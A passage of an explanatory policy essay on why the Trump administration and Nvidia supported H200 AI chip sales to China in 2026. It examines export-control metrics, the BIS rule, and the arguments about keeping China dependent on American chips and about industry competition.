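# Why the Trump Administration and Nvidia Backed H200 Chip Sales to China in 2026

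## The H200 and the decision to allow its sale to China

The H200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip for data centers. The American company Nvidia designs it and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. It came out in March 2024 as the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and by late 2025 Nvidia was selling a faster generation, Blackwell. US export controls kept the H200 out of China until December 8, 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could ship it to approved customers there. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, changed its rules to allow those sales, though exporters still need a license.

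Trump, his officials and Nvidia gave several reasons for the sales. How good those reasons are depends heavily on how powerful the H200 is and on what had already happened with the H20, a weaker chip.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the output. Running the finished model, known as inference, means passing a user's request through those numbers to produce an answer. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time.

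A chip's two most important properties are how many calculations it can complete per second and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast data can move on and off it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire explains that training needs plenty of both because developers run enormous numbers of connected chips on one task for a long time. For inference, memory bandwidth is often more important.

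Developers seem to want ever more of this computing power. Training the biggest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies also need chips to serve customers and to test new methods, and OpenAI spent most of its computing power in 2024 on research. The Carnegie Endowment describes a loop in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. According to McGuire, the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. He also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

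### How powerful the H200 is

US export law puts a single number on a chip's computing power, its total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the formula in a rule of October 2023, which the government's publication site GovInfo carries:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

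In its H200 datasheet, Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but notes in a footnote that this is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and doubles the rate. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP.

Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip, to fit earlier US limits on sales to China. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's newsletter, lists the H20's TPP as about 2,400, which implies about 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) covers a server whose eight Blackwell B200 chips together reach 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is 4,500 trillion per chip, which gives each a TPP of 36,000.

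| Chip | Generation | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | about 300 trillion | about 2,400 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 |

By these figures, the H200 has about 6.6 times the processing power of the H20 and 44% of the B200's. The later B300 has a larger lead because it is fastest with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot compute with. Nvidia's figure for eight B300s works out to 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second per chip, or a TPP of 54,000.

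TPP is a useful measure, but it leaves out memory bandwidth and price. Because it ignores bandwidth, it exaggerates the H20's weakness at inference, where that chip offers good value for some workloads. Price matters because a buyer who cannot get the best chip can buy more of a cheaper one and connect them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that for training with 8-bit numbers the H200 delivers 70% as much computing power per dollar as the B300. On that basis, a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster for roughly 50% more money. But if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers at scale, the H200's computing power per dollar falls to about 20% of the B300's.

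Khan and colleagues opposed unrestricted sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that defended part of Trump's decision, instead stressed the chip's age. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) describes the H200 as a product of a 2022 design from which Nvidia has moved on. Both descriptions are accurate, but age alone is a poor guide to the chip's usefulness. By Khan and colleagues' count, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.

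### From the 2022 controls to the January rule

In October 2022, the Biden administration barred the export to China of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and any chip at least as capable. Becher (2025) writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the ban was meant to keep advanced processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. McGuire describes a wider aim of hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale.

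Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. BIS restricted exports of both in October 2023, and Nvidia announced the H20 the next month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). One tier of the new controls began at a TPP of 2,400, almost exactly the H20's TPP.

The second Trump administration at first restricted chip sales to China more than Biden's had. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a license for them, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls. In August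 BIS approved the sales anyway, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

In September, the Chinese government told its companies not to buy the chip. ITIF saw this as support for Chinese chipmakers, whose products Beijing would rather see in use even if they lag behind. McGuire thinks it was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. Approval for a better chip came within three months, which fits McGuire's explanation. But ITIF could also be right, because a government that wanted to protect its own industry would also have begun by refusing the weakest foreign product.

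Meanwhile, Nvidia wanted to sell China a better chip. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported in October that the administration was considering sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market with half the performance of the B300 at half the price. Trump refused in November. Attention then moved to the H200, and late that month Lutnick said the decision was up to the president (Williams, *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

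Trump announced the decision on Truth Social on December 8. Trump (2025) wrote that he had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", and that 25% would go to the United States. He said the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers". He also blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H20 was one such product, but Nvidia had expected to lose $5.5 billion when it could not sell it, which suggests that customers did want it. Blackwell and its planned successor, Rubin, stayed off limits (Fortune, 2025).

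The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule implementing this decision, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. It now judges each application on its facts, provided that the exporter meets conditions on US supply, volume, customer screening and testing. This case-by-case review is open to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and about 8,000.

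On January 14 Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the tariff might be how the government would collect its cut, since most Nvidia chips are made abroad and would have to enter the United States before going to China.

### Stated reasons and surrounding circumstances

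Trump's own reasons were jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers, and he also gave an assurance about security. His officials put more weight on technological leadership. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the rule itself, BIS called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, but did not explain how selling chips to a rival would secure them.

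David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, offered a fuller version of that idea. During the H20 dispute in July 2025, he argued that Nvidia's chips could act as a bulwark against Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, according to the technology news site Wccftech. On this view, a Chinese company that can't get American chips will buy Huawei's and so help Huawei improve. McGuire rejects the argument but agrees that concern about Huawei partly drove the H200 decision.

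Nvidia, led by its founder and then chief executive Jensen Huang, mostly talked about competition. In a statement to Fox Business, quoted in *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, the company applauded Trump for letting the American chip industry compete and so support well-paid jobs. It added that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", meaning companies on the US government's own trade blacklist.

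Relations with Beijing may also help to explain the decision, though nobody in the administration cited them when announcing it. The United States and China had spent much of 2025 in trade negotiations, and export controls had already been part of the bargaining. The Congressional Research Service notes that in July, BIS dropped license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. According to Wccftech, Sacks hinted that same month that the H20's reprieve was part of a broader give-and-take in the talks.

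That hint concerned the H20. For the H200, neither Trump in his post nor BIS in its release and rule gave the trade talks as a reason. NDTV's *Trump Says US Will Allow Sale Of Nvidia H200 AI Chips* described Trump and Xi as having reached an agreement, but Trump said he had "informed" Xi, who "responded positively", and named nothing that China gave in return. It is reasonable to suspect that the talks played a part, but this remains an inference, and Trump's refusal to allow sales of the B30A while the two sides were negotiating counts somewhat against it.

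The other circumstance is Huang's access to the president. Becher reports that the July reversal on the H20 came after intense lobbying by Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Chapman's Associated Press report, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026), said that the H200 approval reflected Huang's growing power and close relationship with Trump. Nvidia stood to gain from the approval, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) said it might recover billions of dollars in lost business. But Huang did not get everything he asked for. Nvidia had also lobbied for the B30A, and the H200 decision followed weeks of deliberation between Trump and his advisers. An argument that suits Nvidia may still be a good one, so the public case for the sales has to be judged on its content.

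There are four arguments for allowing the sales. The first is that selling American chips keeps Chinese buyers reliant on US technology and holds back Chinese chipmakers. The second is that access to Chinese customers supports American jobs, research and industrial leadership. The third is that a 25% share for the government lets taxpayers gain directly from the sales. The fourth is that limits on who may buy the chips, how many and for what purpose prevent the sales from endangering the United States.

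## The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips

The dependence argument is the administration's most developed case for the sales, and officials first used it to defend the H20. On July 15, 2025, just after the administration let H20 sales resume, Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025). The stack is the chips and the software that runs on them. Quartz reported that Lutnick thought China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the aim was to stay one step ahead of what it could build.

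Sacks focused on Huawei. He told CNBC the same day that the United States should take market share from the company (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he also expected H20 sales to make it harder for Huawei to gain global market share.

In October 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quoted Huang complaining that this share had since fallen to zero. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on April 15, 2026, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

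Lutnick's version of the argument doesn't quite fit the H200. In July 2025 he said that the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chip, but the H200 comes from Nvidia's second-best generation. Sacks nevertheless defended it in December on the same grounds, calling it a "lagging" chip that could take customers from Huawei.

The House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a stricter version in a letter to Lutnick on August 25, 2025. It would allow sales only of chips marginally better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's. The committee accepted that dependence was worth having, but did not think it justified unlimited sales.

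Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Chinese companies with permission to buy American chips will buy them in large numbers.
2. Those chips will replace Chinese ones instead of adding to them.
3. The lost sales will slow Huawei and its manufacturers by costing them revenue and experience.
4. Developers who stay on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, will keep American technology the standard in China and abroad.

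If Chinese companies buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips, and this hurts Huawei, the sales hold back a competitor. The claim about CUDA is a separate one about influence over how people build AI, and it could be true even if Huawei sold every chip it made.

### Whether Chinese companies would buy

Chinese companies want American chips. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) rated the H200 about 30% ahead of the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. He noted that Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government to let them import the H200. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that Chinese AI developers were using more domestic chips but still chose Nvidia's when they could get them.

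But these companies need permission from Beijing as well as from Washington, and within days of Trump's announcement Sacks doubted that Beijing would give it. "They're rejecting our chips," he told Bloomberg Tech on December 12, 2025. He thought China was doing so because it wanted "semiconductor independence". He said the American calculation had included taking market share from Huawei, but the Chinese government had "figured that out".

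Sacks later said he was referring to a *Financial Times* report that China would make buyers justify their purchases. At the time, Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the H200. It was also considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its own chip industry.

Lutnick may have increased Beijing's resistance by saying openly that the aim was to make China dependent. According to a *Financial Times* report summarized by OODA Loop, some senior Chinese leaders found his "addicted" remark insulting, and it strengthened an existing push away from foreign chips.

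Sacks's explanation weakens the premise that China will buy the chips, but it supports the rest of the argument. If Beijing kept H200s out to protect Huawei, it presumably believed that the sales would hurt Huawei. However, as with the H20, Beijing might also have been holding out for better terms. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20, from August 2025, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, also suggested that the Chinese security services might really fear hidden controls in American chips. Of these three motives, only protecting Huawei supports the dependence argument.

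Even a company with both governments' permission has reason not to rely on American chips alone. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said in the same episode that China's big cloud companies were all buying Huawei's chips as a hedge because they didn't know when Washington might cut them off again. So the premise is right about what Chinese companies want, but how many American chips they buy depends on two governments whose policies have shifted.

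### Whether H200s would replace Chinese chips

An H200 replaces a Chinese chip only if the Chinese chip goes unsold or its maker decides not to produce it. This is likely when a Chinese chipmaker has spare capacity and too few customers. If the chipmaker already sells everything it can make, the H200 adds to the total number of chips in China.

Most of the evidence suggests that China has limited capacity to make its own AI chips. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire called Chinese production "severely constrained" and said that Huawei could make only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia makes each year. Published estimates support this, though their figures vary considerably.

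US officials said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Heim compared this with roughly 10 million American chips. The firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output much higher, at about 805,000 in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, The Decoder reported. But much of that output used chip components that TSMC had made in Taiwan. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them by getting around export controls, so the lower figure may be closer to what China could make by itself.

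Epoch AI's newer estimate puts 2026 production at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. To allow for differences in quality, Epoch AI also converts the chips into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and does the same number of calculations per second, so one H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. On this measure, the estimates for 2026 are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

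| Source | Year | Comparison, adjusted for performance | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins | 2025 | US and Chinese chip producers | at least 20 times |
| Phillips-Robins | 2026 | US and Chinese chip producers | at least 50 times |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 times |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Nvidia and Huawei, if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | nearly 200 times |

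The lead varies so much mainly because of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. The United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

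Huawei's production for 2026 shows how tight the supply of HBM is. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and about 80,000 more use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but even at the high end of its estimates, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

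Manufacturing equipment also limits China's chips, though it affects their quality more than their number. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best mass-produced chips have about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's coming Rubin chips. SMIC does have some room to make more AI chips. SemiAnalysis forecast that in 2026 it would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000.

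Prices in China support the same conclusion. In September, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the quoted price of its coming 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000. The 910C had also sold out, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) reported that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory.

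Huawei also says that supply limits its AI chip sales. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that the company was selling as many AI chips as it could make, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). He expected the global supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's supply somewhat later.

A company in that position loses few sales to a foreign competitor. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that 3 million H200s would at least triple the computing power that China could add in a year. Epoch AI's later figures support his estimate. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of the AI computing power made in China at about 80%, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Adding 3 million H200s would bring that to 4.1 million, nearly four times as much.

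Some H200s, however, would replace other Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins points out that Chinese developers already smuggle in banned chips and rent them in countries such as Malaysia, and that many H200s would only replace this access if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands. In the administration's favor, large H200 sales would probably lower the price of Huawei's chips, even if Huawei still sold them all, and so leave it less money to invest.

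That second point suggests that the sales could affect Huawei's output more in later years than this year. Suppose Chinese chipmakers produce the equivalent of 1 million H200s in the first year and would double their output every year without imports, but China also buys 1 million H200s a year. If memory and equipment alone determine Chinese output, it still doubles every year. If output responds to demand, the imports reduce investment, and output grows by only, say, 50% a year.

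| Case (millions of H200s or equivalent) | Chinese output in years 1 to 4 | China's total after 3 years | China's total after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 7 | 15 |
| H200 sales, Chinese output unaffected | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10 | 19 |
| H200 sales, Chinese output responds | 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 | 7.8 | 12.1 |

If the imports don't affect Chinese chip output, China ends up with more computing power. If they slow the growth of that output, China still has more computing power after three years than it would have had without the imports, but less after four. For the two totals to be equal after three years, the imports would have to cut the growth of Chinese output from 100% a year to about 30%.

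The example favors the dependence argument because it assumes fast growth in Chinese production, which leaves more growth for H200 sales to slow. Epoch AI expects much less growth in the near term. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with foreign memory. If Chinese output stays near 1 million a year, selling China 1 million H200s a year would increase its total supply unless the sales eliminated Chinese production entirely.

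Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Holding back growth on that scale would be a real gain for the United States. But the sales would give China extra computing power years earlier, and Heim thinks that AI could become a very big deal within three or four years. The dependence argument is therefore strongest if AI will matter more in the 2030s than in the next few years, which is an odd assumption for an administration that says it is in a race. The security case against the sales rests partly on what China might do with the extra computing power in the meantime.

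### Whether lost sales would slow Huawei

Chipmakers do learn by making and selling chips. The most direct effect is on yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are scattered across each wafer, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of these work, then the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips working. Engineers bring D down by processing many wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting their machines. Halving D would raise the yield of the large chip from 12% to about 35%, nearly tripling the number of usable chips from each wafer.

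Sales also bring in money for research, and customers find faults the designer missed. Epoch AI describes how leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose slow points in the software, which Nvidia then fixes and uses to inform its next design. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks US export controls encourage this by moving more of their work onto Huawei's chips. This is good evidence for the administration's side, especially since the analysis otherwise expects Huawei to stay far behind.

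Huawei's sales did grow while Nvidia was largely absent. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported in 2026 that they would rise by at least 60% that year. Xu said in September that Huawei had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, at least by the figures his company could count. But it is hard to tell how much of this growth Huawei owes to Nvidia's absence, because if Huawei sells everything it makes, getting more memory would also increase its sales.

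The main objection is that Beijing can make sure Huawei has customers. Phillips-Robins writes that the Chinese government has already signaled that it will make companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill in whatever Chinese companies cannot produce. If it manages this well, almost every H200 it lets in will add to China's computing power rather than replace a Huawei chip. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, made a similar point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200. He argued that China will invest in Huawei whatever the United States does, because Xi Jinping will insist on it.

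Heim added that SMIC can improve without making AI chips. Most of the world's chips go into other products, and manufacturers usually try out their newest processes on phone chips. SMIC will therefore learn from making Huawei's phone chips and can later apply that knowledge to AI chips. He compared Nvidia with Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China but did not stop the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

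Proponents can partly answer this by pointing out that Beijing can more easily order a company to buy Huawei's chips than to do its most important work on them. Miller raised the possibility that Chinese companies would buy Ascend chips and "put them in the closet" while building their products on Nvidia's. Huawei would then get the revenue but little useful feedback. Heim doubted that companies would do this, since they worry about losing access to Nvidia, but he agreed that Huawei's software gets worse when fewer people use it.

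Huang also disputes that supply is fixed. According to *Jensen Huang* (2026), a summary of his interview with Patel, he regards shortages of memory, factories and advanced chipmaking machines as two- or three-year problems that companies will solve if they see enough demand. This is plausible for memory. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI have CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, going from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It is less convincing for the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which Epoch AI does not expect China to build until after 2030. In any case, Chinese chipmakers' high prices and long waiting lists in 2026 already showed memory makers that demand was very strong, and a few H200s would have done little to change that.

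Huawei's plans don't suggest that it is waiting for customers. It introduced the 950PR in early 2026 for the part of inference that needs less memory bandwidth, and scheduled the faster 950DT for the fourth quarter. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027, the 970 in late 2028 and the 980 in 2029. In September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

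Huawei's 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H200. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960, which would match the H200 on this measure about three years after the H200 came out. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, as in its CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend chips. According to the Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives, US officials approved H200 sales partly because they judged Huawei's systems to be comparable. Linking chips improves each system's performance but doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

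Phillips-Robins thinks taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, including older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that some Chinese factories can still buy. This is sensible, but the equipment controls would probably account for most of the effect on Huawei's output, because losing a customer makes less difference to that output when Huawei is already struggling to expand.

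Proponents also worry about Huawei's sales outside China. They argue that high prices in a protected home market pay for designing new chips and building factories, so that Huawei can then sell cheaply abroad and take customers from Nvidia in countries the United States wants to keep on its side. In *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a clip from the Patel interview, Huang points to telecommunications equipment, where American exports collapsed after Huawei's rise.

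The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets for such exports. For now, Xu says that Huawei has no plan for a full expansion abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, and that it ships only very small amounts to the few countries that badly want its chips. While the shortage lasts, H200 sales could help Huawei export, because Chinese customers with enough American chips would leave more of Huawei's for foreign buyers. McGuire also worries that, with enough H200s, Chinese cloud companies could build data centers around the world and compete with American cloud companies, which they have so far lacked the chips to do.

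### Whether developers would stay with CUDA

The argument about software is separate and in some ways better. Most AI developers write their programs with the PyTorch toolkit. When a program needs to multiply two large tables of numbers, PyTorch passes the job to a smaller program written for a particular type of chip. For Nvidia's chips, that smaller program is normally written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Nvidia and its customers have spent years making thousands of these smaller programs fast and reliable.

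A company that wants to move to Huawei has to replace its Nvidia-specific software with versions for Huawei's platform, CANN. It must then check that its models still give the right results, adjust how thousands of chips share the work, and teach its staff to find faults in an unfamiliar system. These switching costs are mostly one-time, but the company's systems may also run somewhat slower for as long as Huawei's software remains worse than Nvidia's.

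Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and it uses DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips to show how hard CANN is to work with. Epoch AI says Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Hardware faults may also have contributed to the failure, since Heim mentions that Huawei's chips overheat.

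Alperovitch thinks switching away from Nvidia would be easy. "Chips aren't cocaine," he told ChinaTalk, noting that Google and Amazon have their own AI chips and that two of the best American models were reportedly trained on them. He expects Chinese companies to switch to Huawei "in days or weeks" once its chips are good enough, partly because AI can now rewrite the code. The American examples show that a leading developer can stop relying on CUDA. But Google and Amazon have some of the best engineers and chips that work well, and DeepSeek's failure suggests that "days or weeks" was far too optimistic for Huawei's chips at the time.

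Heim's view is more persuasive. He treats leaving CUDA as a painful one-time transition that companies will eventually make, as Google did when it moved to its own chips. On this view, sales can delay the transition but can't prevent it. Many Chinese companies have already done part of the work, because they use Huawei's chips as a hedge and must keep their software working on both platforms. The more often they do this, the easier it becomes to leave Nvidia completely.

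Switching away from CUDA may also be getting easier. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, admitted to reporters in September 2026 that CUDA had an overwhelming advantage two years earlier, because academic researchers had grown up with it. He said this had changed in the past 18 months because newer models need more specialized code than PyTorch can efficiently produce. According to Liao, developers have to write that code in new programming languages anyway, and these languages make CUDA less important. Liao has an interest in saying so, but Huawei has made changes that support his account. The Ascend 950 includes hardware for the method CUDA uses to run programs, and Huawei has released much of CANN as open-source software so that outside developers can improve it.

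Huang is more concerned that Chinese models will help spread Huawei's technology abroad. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download. If those models ran best on Huawei's chips, foreign companies that wanted to use them would have a reason to buy those chips, and foreign programmers would have a reason to learn CANN. More users would lead to better software, which would attract more users. Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any chip and asked why that would stop being true. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimize its model for Huawei's design, which would put American companies at a disadvantage.

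This could happen, but developers who want their models used worldwide also have good reason to make them run well on Nvidia's chips, which will be far more common for years. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026. A Chinese model that ran badly on Nvidia's chips would lose most of its potential users outside China.

Patel's broader objection, in *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), was that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones sold well in China for years without locking Chinese customers into American technology. Huang called the assumption that Nvidia would lose anyway "a losing mindset". CUDA is probably harder to leave than a car brand, because drivers can switch without rewriting any code. But Huang's answer doesn't explain why the Chinese government would let its most important companies stay dependent on a foreign supplier once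 they had a tolerable alternative. In the CFR collection, the China specialist Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and later build its own. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply about 86% of a $67 billion home market for AI chips by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

It is also unclear what the United States would gain from dependence while it lasted. Nvidia would earn money, but Heim points out that using CUDA does not make a Chinese model reflect American values or give Washington a say in how anyone uses it. He would rather let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centers that American companies run, since the owner can later refuse service. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, the only leverage left is over future supplies and support. To use it, Washington would have to threaten to stop sales, as it did with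 the H20 in April 2025, and every such threat makes Huawei's chips more attractive. Xu gave this as a reason for China to make its own chips even if they are worse, saying the country could not go on with a supplier that offers to sell one day and refuses the next.

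## The argument that the US chip industry should be allowed to compete

The competition argument starts from the money American companies would earn by selling H200s, whether or not those sales held back Huawei. In its January 2026 statement, Nvidia said that letting the industry compete would support well-paid jobs and American manufacturing, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia also told Fox Business that sales to vetted customers meant "real jobs for real Americans".

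The rule also covers Nvidia's American rival AMD, whose MI325X the Bureau of Industry and Security named alongside the H200. When the administration agreed in July 2025 to review licenses for AMD's weaker MI308, the company applauded the administration's "commitment to U.S. AI leadership" and its progress in trade negotiations (RTTNews, *AMD To Resume AI Chip Shipments To China*). But AMD expected little revenue from China after the January rule. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast only $100 million from AI chips there for the first quarter, all under a license that predated the rule (Gairola, 2026). Nvidia, which spoke for the whole industry, seems to have had most of the money at stake.

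Huang gave a fuller defense in *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with Patel. He described AI as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom, chips above it and applications at the top, and said the United States should try to win every layer. In his view, keeping Nvidia out of China sacrifices the chip layer to protect the companies that make AI models. He put China at about 40% of the world's technology industry. He conceded that Nvidia might lose there anyway, but saw no reason to give up the market without trying. He also said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China.

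The argument has three premises:

1. Sales to China bring American chip companies revenue that they could not earn elsewhere.
2. The companies use that revenue to pay for research and American jobs.
3. The research and jobs keep the United States ahead in AI.

### Whether Nvidia's research depends on China

Readers can use Nvidia's accounts to check the link between China and research. The revenue figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the research figures from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is almost the same as calendar 2025.

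| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from customers based in China | China's share | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

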